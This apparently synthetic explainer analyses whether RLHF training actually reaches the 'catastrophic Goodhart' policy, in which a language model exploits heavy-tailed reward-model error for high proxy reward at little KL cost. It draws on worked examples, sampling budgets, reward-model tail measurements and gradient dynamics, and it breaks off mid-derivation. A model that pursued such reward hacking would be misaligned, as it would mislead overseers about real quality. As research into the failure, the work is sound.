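# Do policies trained by RLHF reach the failure predicted for the exact KL-optimal policy?

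## What does the theory predict, and for which policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on text, towards answers that people prefer. A language model assigns a probability to every string that could follow a prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy and each finished string is an output. Developers start from a model that already writes fluently, the base policy π0. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and train a second network on these judgments. This network, the reward model, gives any answer a single score. Developers then train the policy to produce answers with high scores.

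The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. It is usually fitted by assuming that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the zero level of these scores is arbitrary for each prompt, and that scores for answers unlike the labelled ones are extrapolated. Where comparisons are scarce, the errors can be enormous. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers whose true values are 1, 0 and 0. Suppose people compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. There is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours the third answer, and if it does, the best-fitting score for the third answer is infinitely higher than the score for the first.

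Let U be the proxy reward (the score that training maximizes), V the true utility (the value that people want), and X the error, so that U = V + X. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when X is prone to extreme values, in a sense made precise below, some policies have enormous U and almost no drift from the base policy π0, but V no better than π0's. They named this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

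Drift here means KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) )

The sum runs over outputs y. Each term is the logarithm of how much likelier the output has become, weighted by its probability under the new policy, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Because of the weighting, an output can become a million times likelier and add almost nothing to the total, as long as it stays rare. Standard RLHF maximizes the expected proxy reward minus a penalty on this quantity:

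E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π0)

A large β keeps the policy close to π0, while a small β allows strong optimization. Nobody computes the sum in practice. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the reward model's score at the end of the answer and spread the penalty over its tokens, the fragments of text that the model emits one by one. The penalty for each token is β times the difference between its new and base log-probabilities. Some developers leave the penalty out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training runs that succeeded without it, and adds that a KL penalty limits how far a policy can move towards a flawed proxy but does not correct the proxy.

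### The exact optimum

Suppose that training could choose any probability distribution over outputs, separately for each prompt. Zhao sets out the standard derivation of the best one. Add a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to the probability of each output, and set the result to zero. This yields a condition: at the optimum, the penalized reward

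U(y) − β · log( π(y) / π0(y) )

has the same value for every output y. Solving for π gives

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β).

This is the exact optimum, which many papers call the exponentially tilted policy. Substituting it back into the objective gives an identity that holds for any policy π:

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π0) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

KL divergence is never negative, so no policy scores above β · log Z, and only π* reaches that score. As β grows, π* approaches π0. As β shrinks towards zero, π* concentrates on the highest-reward outputs that the base policy can produce. Zhao notes that the formula cannot be evaluated for a large language model, because nobody can enumerate the model's outputs, and that PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, only approximately maximizes the objective.

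### What a heavy tail does to the penalty

The tail of a distribution, written F̄(x), is the probability of a value above x. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(sx) · F̄(x) grows without limit as x grows, for every s > 0. This means the tail shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. Student's t-distribution and the lognormal are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

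Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers. If Q is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any budget ε > 0, there is a distribution P whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from Q is below ε. To construct P, the proof shifts Q so that its mean is zero and picks a constant c above M and a threshold t above c. It then scales up the probabilities beyond t by a constant factor until they total c/t, and scales down the probabilities below t to compensate. Every value in the tail exceeds t, so the tail contributes at least (c/t) · t = c to the mean, and the rest contributes almost nothing when t is large.

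The heavy tail matters for the cost. The KL divergence of P from Q is approximately

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / F̄(t) ),

which is less than (c/t) · log(1/F̄(t)). If the tail were exponential, F̄(t) = e^(−at), that logarithm would equal at, the two factors of t would cancel, and the cost would settle near ac however far out one placed the threshold. With a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) eventually falls below at for every positive a. The cost therefore drops below ac for every a, which is to say that it goes to zero. For a tail that falls as t⁻³, raising the mean by 10 with a threshold of one million costs about 0.0003 nats.

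Theorem 2 covers the case where Q is light-tailed. Bounding the KL divergence then also bounds the mean of P, which approaches the mean of Q as the KL divergence goes to zero. The identity for the exact optimum explains why. It can be rearranged to give E_π[U] ≤ β · log Z + β · KL(π‖π0) for any β. This bound is finite for at least some values of β when the tail is light, because Z is finite there, whereas a heavy tail makes Z infinite for every β and the inequality gives no bound.

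Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. It requires that the model build an answer by appending tokens, with no outside randomness, and that the reward depend only on the finished text. RLHF meets both conditions. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete answer by one of two factors, depending on which side of t its reward lies. Answers on the same side keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over answers equals the divergence between the two distributions of reward, and Theorem 1 applies. The next-token probabilities of the reweighted distribution then define an actual policy.

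By Corollary 1, if V is light-tailed under the base policy and errors make U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose KL divergence approaches zero, whose expected U goes to infinity, and whose expected V approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. The claim about U follows from Theorem 3. The claim about V follows from Theorem 2, because a small KL divergence can change the mean of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. The argument works even if X and V are dependent, but it requires U to be heavy-tailed, and the paper's measurements of two open reward models were consistent with light tails.

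Theorems 1 and 3 show that certain policies exist, but they don't identify the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective. The paper's Theorem 4 does concern that policy, and its result is favorable. If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the exact optimum's expected V grows without limit as β goes to zero.

### One output with a reward of 1,000

A small example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that one output, the spike, has probability 10⁻⁹ under the base policy and a proxy reward of 1,000, while all other outputs have a reward of about 0. The spike is no more useful than any other output, so its reward of 1,000 is entirely error. Its probability is based on Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which Kwa and colleagues use to illustrate Theorem 1. That distribution has roughly 10⁻⁹ of its probability above 1,000.

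With c = 1 and the threshold just under 1,000, the theorem's construction raises the spike's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1/1,000 and the expected reward from a millionth to 1. The spike contributes 0.001 × log(10⁶) ≈ 0.0138 nats to the KL divergence, and the slightly lower probability of every other output subtracts about 0.001, leaving about 0.013 nats. The policy behaves exactly as the base policy does in 999 answers out of 1,000.

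Under the exact KL-optimal policy, with only two possible rewards, the odds of the spike against everything else are 10⁻⁹ · exp(1000/β), so the log odds are 1000/β − 20.7. The odds are even at β = 1000/20.7 ≈ 48 and change very quickly on either side of that value, because the reward of 1,000 multiplies any small change in 1/β.

| β | Spike probability | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
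| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 72.4 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 17 | 0.27 |
| 48.3 | 0.50 | about 500 | 9.7 |
| 40 | 0.986 | 986 | 20.4 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 1,000 | 20.7 |

The optimal policy switches almost completely to the spike as β falls. At β = 100 it rarely produces the spike. At β = 40 it produces little else, and its KL divergence is close to the maximum of 20.7 nats, the natural logarithm of a billion.

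The theorem's policy appears in the table as the exact optimum at β ≈ 72.4, but it is far from optimal when optimization is stronger. At β = 40 it scores 1 − 40 × 0.013 ≈ 0.5 on the training objective, whereas the exact optimum scores about 172. It is also far from stationary. The spike's penalized reward under this policy is 1000 − 40 × 13.8 ≈ 447, compared with roughly zero for all other outputs, so a gradient step computed from the full distribution would raise the spike's probability further. This low-KL policy is stationary only within a narrow band of β.

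The two policies would also affect users differently. Suppose that the spike is harmful, with V = −10, and all other answers have V = 0. The theorem's policy then loses 0.01 of expected utility, while the exact optimum at β = 40 loses almost all 10. Corollary 1 covers only the first case, because its guarantee about V depends on a KL divergence near zero. The spike would also be easier to detect in samples from the exact optimum, which would repeat the same string, than in samples from the theorem's policy, which would nearly always be ordinary answers.

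Some developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Some theorists, including Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, model RLHF as reward maximization under a KL cap. The best policy under a cap is still exponentially tilted, and the cap determines how strong the tilt is. In the spike example, a cap of 1 nat gives the spike a probability of about 0.06 and the policy an expected reward of about 59. A tight cap therefore produces the low-KL kind of policy that the theorem describes, while a small fixed β produces the high-KL kind.

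### When there is no optimum

The reward has a maximum in the spike example but not in Corollary 1, where expected U can go to infinity, and in that setting the exact optimum does not exist. The formula for π* divides by Z, the base policy's average of exp(U/β), and for a heavy-tailed U that average is infinite for every positive β, almost by definition. Theorem 3 gives the same conclusion without the formula. For any M and ε, there is a policy with reward above M and KL divergence below ε, which therefore scores above M − βε on the training objective. Since M can be arbitrarily large, no policy has the highest score. The optimum can also fail to exist when the tail is light. If the reward's tail falls exactly as e^(−ax), Z is finite only when β exceeds 1/a.

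Actual language models avoid the problem because a finite context window allows only finitely many strings, each with a finite score. Z is therefore a finite sum, and there is exactly one optimum for every positive β. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a distribution over a finite set cannot technically be heavy-tailed. They call a reward or error "effectively" heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution models it well over its range.

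This repair approximately preserves the theorem's policies. In the spike example, the smallest KL divergence that gains one unit of reward is still only 0.013 nats, though it can no longer fall to zero. An exact optimum now exists, and as β shrinks it moves onto the highest-scoring strings. Its KL divergence rises to the logarithm of one over their base probability, which is 20.7 nats for the spike. The abrupt switch also happens without a single isolated output. If the spike is replaced by a smooth tail that falls as t⁻³ and stops at 1,000, the optimum still jumps to the top of the range, at β of about 44 instead of 48.

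So on a finite set of strings, strong optimization leads to high reward at high KL. Corollary 1's combination of unlimited reward and vanishing KL has no exact equivalent in this setting.

### Four policies that the literature runs together

Arguments about catastrophic Goodhart often move between four different objects.

1. A policy that exists. Theorem 3 provides one, with high U and low KL, and is silent on how anyone would arrive at it.
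2. The exact optimum, π0·exp(U/β)/Z, which is unique whenever Z is finite.
3. The limit of training: wherever a given algorithm would settle if it ran forever, usually under the further assumption of exact gradients.
4. The trained policy, which an actual run of PPO or of GRPO (a related algorithm that scores each output against a group of outputs for the same prompt) ends with, after a finite number of steps on a finite number of samples.

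Kwa and colleagues describe the policies in their theorem as one family of high-performing policies, but do not claim that training produces them. They write that "the outcome depends on RL training dynamics". KL divergence might go to zero, which would be catastrophic Goodhart, but they thought it more likely that reward and KL would both go to infinity, which could allow V to grow as well.

They still expected the failure in some settings. One is an objective that passes expected reward through a bounded function such as a sigmoid, because once that term saturates, the policy can improve the objective only by lowering its KL divergence. Another is a cap on KL, which they discuss through a toy model in which an AI can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. When U is already large, lowering quality frees more of the KL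 budget than exploiting the reward model less often, so they thought V would likely end up no better than the base policy's. Both arguments assume that the optimizer reaches the policy the objective favours.

Zhu and colleagues, writing some months before *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explicitly make the same assumption, that policy gradient converges to the closed-form solution (their λ is 1/β). They then calculate how true reward and KL divergence vary with λ. Their account of overoptimization, in which true utility falls while proxy reward keeps rising, therefore describes the exact optimum at different optimization strengths. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) uses the closed form to motivate the entire class of policies that it analyses. Zhang and colleagues restate the existence theorem and then explain catastrophic Goodhart through exponential tilting,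 which can put disproportionate probability on extreme rewards. That step is sound for their capped version of the problem, on finitely many strings, because the optimum under a tight cap is a low-KL policy. At a fixed β it holds only in a narrow band, as the spike example shows. The formula does not establish in either version that a training run reaches the tilted policy.

There are good reasons to doubt that RLHF training always reaches the KL-optimal policy. The objective is concave in the output probabilities, which is why it has a unique maximum, but it is not concave in the parameters that training adjusts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that the objective is non-concave even for the simplest possible policy, a table with a separate parameter for every output, and that this has made guarantees of efficient optimization hard to obtain. Its analysis assumes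 exact gradients and a vanishingly small learning rate. Real training cannot compute exact gradients, because there are far too many outputs to sum over.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that a trained policy can remain far from the optimal one even when the gradients are exact. They construct a problem with one prompt, rewards no greater than 1, and a base policy that gives a best answer at least one time in six. Plain gradient ascent on the RLHF objective raises the average reward at every step, but for a long time it also drives the probability of the best answers down to an exponentially small value. As the policy produces those answers less often, the gradient towards them nearly vanishes. To get within ε of the maximum reward, the algorithm needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, with or without a KL penalty towards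 the base policy.

In that construction, training has a good limit, but a run of any practical length stops far short of it. The rewards are bounded by 1, so the result does not transfer directly to an output with a reward of 1,000, which contributes a thousand times more to the gradient at the same probability. That output, however, starts with a probability of one in a billion instead of one in six.

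## Does a training run ever sample the outputs the theory depends on?

PPO and GRPO sample on-policy, so they learn only from answers that the current policy generates. At each step, the policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The exact optimum, however, depends on the score of every string, including the one-in-a-billion string whose score spikes. Whether training can get near that optimum therefore depends first on how many answers a run samples.

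### How many outputs a run contains

The number of answers sampled in a training run is the number of steps times the prompts per step times the answers per prompt. Developers do not always publish all three figures. In *Rufus-Air*, which documents an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) complain that reports disclose the least about the details another team would need.

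In three papers that report the figures, the number of sampled outputs ranges from about 2 million to 5.3 million. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions per step, with 16 answers to each, or 5.3 million outputs. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports 2,604 steps of 48 prompts, with 16 answers to each, for every reinforcement learning stage of a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, or 2.0 million outputs per stage. In *Knapsack RL* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained several models on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps of 256 prompts, with eight answers to each, or 2.05 million outputs.

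Smaller runs are common. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which uses PPO to teach a model to use tools, counts 640,000 outputs, and the settings in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) multiply out to 471,000. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), where each output is a whole attempt at a robotics task, used only 2,304 to reach its reported model. The largest count, up to 295 million, comes from a toy problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to solve mazes on a 17-by-17 grid for 9,000 steps, with up to 128 attempts at each of 256 mazes per step. The paper calls this setting very expensive.

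If every output came from the base policy, a run of N outputs would include the spike at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^N.

| Run | Outputs | Chance of at least one spike |
|---|---|---|
| *AgenticRoboRL* | 2,304 | 0.0002% |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 471,000 | 0.05% |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 640,000 | 0.06% |
| *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* | 2.0 million | 0.2% |
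| Li and colleagues, *Knapsack RL* | 2.05 million | 0.2% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 5.3 million | 0.5% |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* | 295 million | 26% |

A million sampled outputs give a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-billion output. A 50% chance would take about 693 million, or 130 runs the size of R1-Zero's. Training the 7-billion-parameter model in *Knapsack RL* took about 1,400 hours on A100 graphics processors, and at the same rate a billion outputs would take roughly 680,000 hours.

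These chances assume that the policy stays at π0, but training changes the policy and may move it towards the spike or away from it. The totals in the table are also too high unless every prompt has its own spike, because each prompt has its own exact optimum. If only one prompt has a spike, only the answers to that prompt count. R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times, which is about 26 answers per question, and the *Knapsack RL* runs produced about 114 answers to each of 17,917 prompts. The chance of sampling the spike is then about 26 in a billion for R1-Zero and 114 in a billion for the *Knapsack RL* runs.

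Most of the runs in the table also reward answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, rather than answers that people prefer. Training against a learned model of preferences tends to be shorter. For the main DeepSeek-R1 model, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking (high scores without real quality). If the batch size stayed at 512, those 400 steps contained about 205,000 outputs, and the reward model scored only some of them. DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7 in the second stage, which makes unlikely tokens even rarer. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last of their eight stages to shorten training on a reward that a model can game.

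Reward hacking that appears after a few hundred steps almost certainly comes from outputs much more common than the spike. A sample of 205,000 outputs would have a 0.02% chance of containing the spike.

### The average run and the typical run

The theory's exact gradients include the spike at every step. A real run behaves differently because of how training estimates a gradient. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log odds of the spike against everything else. If p is the spike's probability, the expected reward is 1000p, and its derivative with respect to the log odds is 1000 · p(1 − p), which is about 10⁻⁶ at the start of training.

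Training estimates this derivative by multiplying each output's reward by the derivative of its log-probability, then averaging over the batch. For the spike, the derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p, or almost exactly 1. Every other output has a reward of about 0, so a batch of 1,000 outputs without the spike gives an estimate of about zero. A batch with one spike gives 1000 × 1/1000 = 1, which is a million times too large. One batch in a million contains the spike, so the estimate is correct on average, but no individual batch gives a value near the true one.

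Whole runs split in the same way. On average, one in 1,000 runs of a million outputs each will sample the spike. The others proceed as if the spike's reward were zero, and if they approach any optimum, it is the one for a reward function without the spike. An analysis with exact gradients therefore does not describe 99.9% of runs.

Larger batches reduce ordinary sampling noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a Qwen3 model with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and between 64 and 4,096 prompts per update. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, the typical size of the gradient fell nearly as the inverse square root of the batch size, as expected if it were mostly noise. The decline slowed at the top of the range, where doubling the batch reduced the gradient to 0.82 of its previous size, compared with 0.71 for pure noise. With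 adjusted learning rates, runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts per update learned about equally well from the same total number of answers, which gives some support for measuring a run's budget by its total output.

None of this helps with the spike. Even an update with 4,096 prompts contains only 32,768 answers, and 99.997% of such updates would not include the spike. A developer who enlarged the batch would see the gradient settle on the value it has without the spike. The spread of rewards within the batch would not reveal the problem either, because every reward would be about 0.

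### Rare successes in ordinary training

Sampling budgets already fall short for events far commoner than the spike. In *Knapsack RL*, Li and colleagues calculate how far short for mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong produces no gradient. If a prompt has success rate p and the policy writes N answers to it,

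Pr(non-zero gradient) = 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

The number of answers that makes this probability at least α is approximately

N = ln(1 − α) / ln(max{p, 1 − p}),

and the average number needed before the first non-zero gradient is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1. For a success rate of 0.5 the average is 3 answers. For a success rate of 0.01 it is 100, and a 90% chance of a non-zero gradient takes 229. Li and colleagues found that the usual eight answers per prompt are enough only for success rates between about 0.1 and 0.9. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, the same formulas give a billion answers on average and 2.3 billion for a 90% chance.

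The shortage appeared in their training runs. Early in the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of prompts with only wrong answers peaked near 95%. The share of answers that contributed to the gradient stayed below 60% throughout and had dropped to about 20% by step 1,000. They then sampled more answers for harder prompts, up to 93 for some, without raising the total. At the end, about a fifth of the prompts still had a success rate of zero. Of these, 577 had produced at least one correct answer during the run, so sampling a rare success is evidently not always enough for the model to learn it.

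The formula applies only partly to RLHF. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so nearly every group produces some gradient and training does not stall. The policy keeps learning from the differences between ordinary answers, which are unrelated to the spike. The average wait to sample the spike is still 1/p.

Common practice lengthens that wait for any prompt on which high reward is rare. In most stages of their recipe, Chang and colleagues drop prompts that the model never solves. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a method that first draws a few trial answers to each prompt and postpones the prompt if fewer than 12.5% succeed. In *AgenticRoboRL*, a group of six attempts supplied no training data if all six earned the same reward. These are sensible ways to save computation when the reward is a reliable check on the answer, but they also steer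 computation away from outcomes the policy hardly ever produces, good or bad.

*Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's exploration support set as the strings whose probability under the current policy exceeds some threshold, and calls the strings below it "practically unreachable" on a limited budget. If no string with the maximum reward is in the set, training cannot make progress towards one. The definition doesn't specify the threshold, but one over the number of outputs sampled in the run is a natural choice. For a run of a million outputs that is 10⁻⁶, and the spike's probability is 1,000 times smaller.

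### A smooth tail instead of a spike

Finite sampling is most likely to protect the policy when the extreme output is an isolated spike, because no outputs lie between it and the ordinary ones. The heavy-tailed distributions in the theorems are usually smoother. Suppose the error X follows Pr(X > t) = t⁻³ for every t above 1. The probability of an error above 1,000 is then 10⁻⁹, the same as the spike's, but there are also outputs with errors of 20, 50 and 300.

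The expected maximum of N independent draws from this distribution is about 1.35 · N^(1/3), or about 135 for a million draws. In a million draws, the chance that at least one exceeds 100 is 63%, but the chance that at least one exceeds 1,000 is only 0.1%. A million draws from a standard exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, have an expected maximum of about 14. Finite sampling therefore cuts off the far end of the heavy tail, but the sampled values still extend much further than they would with a light tail.

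For a gain of about one unit of reward, the theorem's shift of probability to outputs above a threshold t has the following cost.

| Threshold t | Pr(X > t) | Outputs needed to expect one above t | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 0.0017 |

A run of a million outputs should sample one output above 100, which gives at least some information about the tail reweighted in the second row. Moving the threshold from 100 to 1,000 cuts the KL divergence about sixfold but multiplies the number of outputs needed by 1,000. A limited budget therefore rules out the vanishing KL of Corollary 1 first, while a policy can still gain reward from error alone at a small KL divergence, 0.08 nats instead of 0.01.

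The exact optimum is more sensitive to the truncation. It jumps to the top of the range when β falls to about 44 if the tail stops at 1,000, but only when β falls to about 8 if the tail stops at 135, where a million samples typically end. At β = 20, almost all outputs of the exact optimum for the full reward have errors near 1,000, while the exact optimum for the truncated reward barely differs from the base policy. A training run can at best approach the optimum for the truncated reward until its policy changes enough to produce higher-scoring outputs.

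### What sampling has revealed about real reward models

Sampling limits tests of whether real reward models have tails like this, much as it limits training. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. For Starling, they also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had written.

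The Pythia-based model's scores for random strings were approximately normal. Starling's scores for the sequences from Llama were also approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side than the high side. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail but other diagnostics were consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama sequences, since a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

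Those 16,000 sequences are good evidence against a tail that is heavy from the start. If Starling's scores had followed the t⁻³ distribution, the largest would have been around 34, against a median of 1.3, which would have stood out on any plot. But the sequences are no evidence about a tail that begins at outputs rarer than one in 16,000. If Starling had a spike with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the sample would have had a 0.0016% chance of including it. A training run of a million outputs samples about 60 times as many as this measurement did, so it could find extreme rewards that the measurement missed.

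Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for strings that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.2377, while Llama's ordinary output averaged 0.3329. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,339.7, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) ≈ 13.35 nats. Expected reward would rise by only 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) ≈ 0.019. The paper gives 0.02571, which does not follow from its own figures, but the gain is tiny either way.

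That is about 700 nats per unit of reward, compared with 0.013 nats in the spike example. According to the paper, a policy could gain far more reward with the same KL divergence by conditioning, which means keeping only the base policy's highest-scoring outputs. With 13.35 nats, every answer could come from the top 1 in 630,000 outputs. It would take about 10⁵⁸² samples from Llama to produce the string once, and the exact optimum would favour it only if β were below 0.0014.

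The string is too improbable, and its reward too modest, to cause catastrophic Goodhart. That failure requires a very large reward on outputs that are rare but not absurdly so, such as those with a probability of one in a billion. Random sampling does not come close to reaching outputs that rare, and the string is hundreds of orders of magnitude rarer still, so the two measurements provide little evidence about the range between them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search the whole space of strings and cannot rule out a heavier tail.

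### Would extreme outputs stand out in training?

An early version of the theorem was posted online with the claim that it could be impossible to tell the low-KL policy from the base policy by its answers alone. A reader objected that training would have to produce the extreme outputs in order to learn them. Developers might overlook a few rare outputs, the reader argued, but outputs with rewards high enough to change the policy drastically should be trivial to catch as outliers. The reader allowed for one exception, in which a model works out its own reward function and produces the high-reward outputs without ever having sampled them, but considered it much more speculative.

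The objection is right about the spike. A program that records the highest reward in each batch would flag a score of 1,000 among scores of about 0, and it could check all five million outputs of a run like R1-Zero's with very little computation. The objection is weaker for the smooth tail, because a million outputs would include about ten with errors above 46 and one above 100, with no gap between the outliers and the rest. A developer could read the top few answers but would still have to choose a cutoff between good answers and errors.

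One author accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". He replied that his main concern was future kinds of reinforcement learning that optimize better, so that a model pursues its reward even in situations it never encountered in training. Such training might also be opaque. For example, if an agent simulated situations internally without writing them out, there would be no outliers to inspect. He added that he had no particular sense that the field was moving in this direction.

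With an optimizer of that kind, learning would no longer depend on sampling, so the number of outputs sampled would no longer limit what a run could find. Current training already weakens this dependence somewhat, because all outputs share the same parameters. An update based on sampled answers also changes the probability of answers that the policy has never written.

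## What do finite gradient steps do to a rare output with a very high reward?

Suppose every training step used the exact gradient, which would remove the sampling problem and weight the spike's reward of 1,000 by its true probability. Suppose also that the policy was tabular, meaning that it had one free logit θ(y) for each output and a softmax function turned the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A run of finite length might still stop far from the exact optimum, and how far depends on the update rule. The two standard rules, the natural gradient and the plain gradient, have nearly opposite effects on a rare output with a very high reward.

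### The natural gradient: a tilt that grows with each step

Plain gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move, while the natural gradient uses the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities. For a tabular policy, the natural gradient coincides with mirror descent, in which each new policy maximizes a linear approximation of the training objective minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy, where η is the step size. This extra term only keeps each step short and is separate from the objective's KL penalty, weighted by β, which still measures drift from the base policy.

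*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the solution for a general reference policy. With one reward per answer, it becomes

π_{k+1} ∝ π0^(ηβ) · π_k^(1−ηβ) · exp(ηU).

Let L_k = log(π_k/π0), leaving out constants that are the same for every output. Taking logarithms of the update gives L_{k+1} = (1 − ηβ) · L_k + ηU. Training starts at the base policy, so L_0 = 0, L_1 = ηU and L_2 = ηU · (1 + (1 − ηβ)). The terms form a geometric series, whose sum gives

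π_k ∝ π0 · exp(c_k · U), where c_k = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^k) / β.

This is the formula for the exact optimum with c_k in place of 1/β. At first c_k grows by about η per step, then it levels off at 1/β. A run that stops after k steps therefore ends at the exact optimum for a penalty of 1/c_k, which is larger than β.

*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proves that this kind of update converges quickly. The paper uses an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, but adding β · log π0(y) to each output's reward makes the two objectives the same. With a single prompt, the paper's bound on the largest error in any log-probability is multiplied by 1 − ηβ at every step. If η = 1/β, the algorithm reaches the optimum in one step.

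In the spike example, even odds at β ≈ 48.3 correspond to c_k = 1/48.3 ≈ 0.0207. With a step size of 0.01, reaching that value takes three or four steps.

| Step | c_k (β = 1) | Spike probability (β = 1) | c_k (β = 40) | Spike probability (β = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.0199 | 0.31 | 0.0160 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.0297 | 0.9999 | 0.0196 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0394 | almost 1 | 0.0218 | 0.74 |
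| 5 | 0.0490 | almost 1 | 0.0231 | 0.91 |
| Limit | 1 | almost 1 | 0.0250 | 0.986 |

If β is above 48.3, c_k never reaches 0.0207 and the spike never takes over, however long training lasts.

With smaller steps (η = 0.001, β = 1), the spike's probability reaches about 0.001 at step 14, where the policy is almost the one that Theorem 1 constructs. The spike makes up half of all answers by step 21 and 99.9% by step 28. Early stopping could therefore produce the low-KL form of catastrophic Goodhart, but only if the run happened to end within a few steps of step 14. Otherwise the spike either remains negligible or takes over, and the second case fits Kwa and colleagues' expectation that reward and KL divergence would more likely rise together.

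Under this rule, a much rarer spike takes over only slightly later. With η = 0.01 and β = 1, lowering its base probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ makes it take over at step 5 instead of step 3, because the required c_k depends on the logarithm of the probability. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for mirror descent without a KL penalty. After t steps, the expected reward is within log(1/p0)/(ηt) of its maximum, where p0 is the base policy's probability of giving a best answer.

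An unbounded heavy tail leaves the exact optimum undefined, and it also breaks this rule at the first step, no matter how small η is. Cutting off the tail restores a solution, but the longer the tail, the smaller the tilt that moves the policy to the top of the range. For a tail that falls as t⁻³, the policy jumps there at c ≈ 0.023 if the tail stops at 1,000, and at c ≈ 0.00004 if it stops at one million.

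The tilt can also grow beyond 1/β if developers periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that k such rounds, each run to its optimum, are equivalent to a single round with a penalty of β/k. With β = 100, the spike's probability would be 0.00002 after one round, 0.33 after two and 0.9999 after three. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference and lowering β gave similar proxy rewards, but resetting gave significantly higher true reward. The derivation cannot explain this difference in true reward, which the paper attributes to optimization dynamics, so the formula only partly predicts what a trained network does.

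### The plain gradient: common outputs first

Plain gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to the derivative of the objective. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give that derivative for expected reward without a penalty:

∂E_π[U] / ∂θ(y) = π(y) · (U(y) − E_π[U]).

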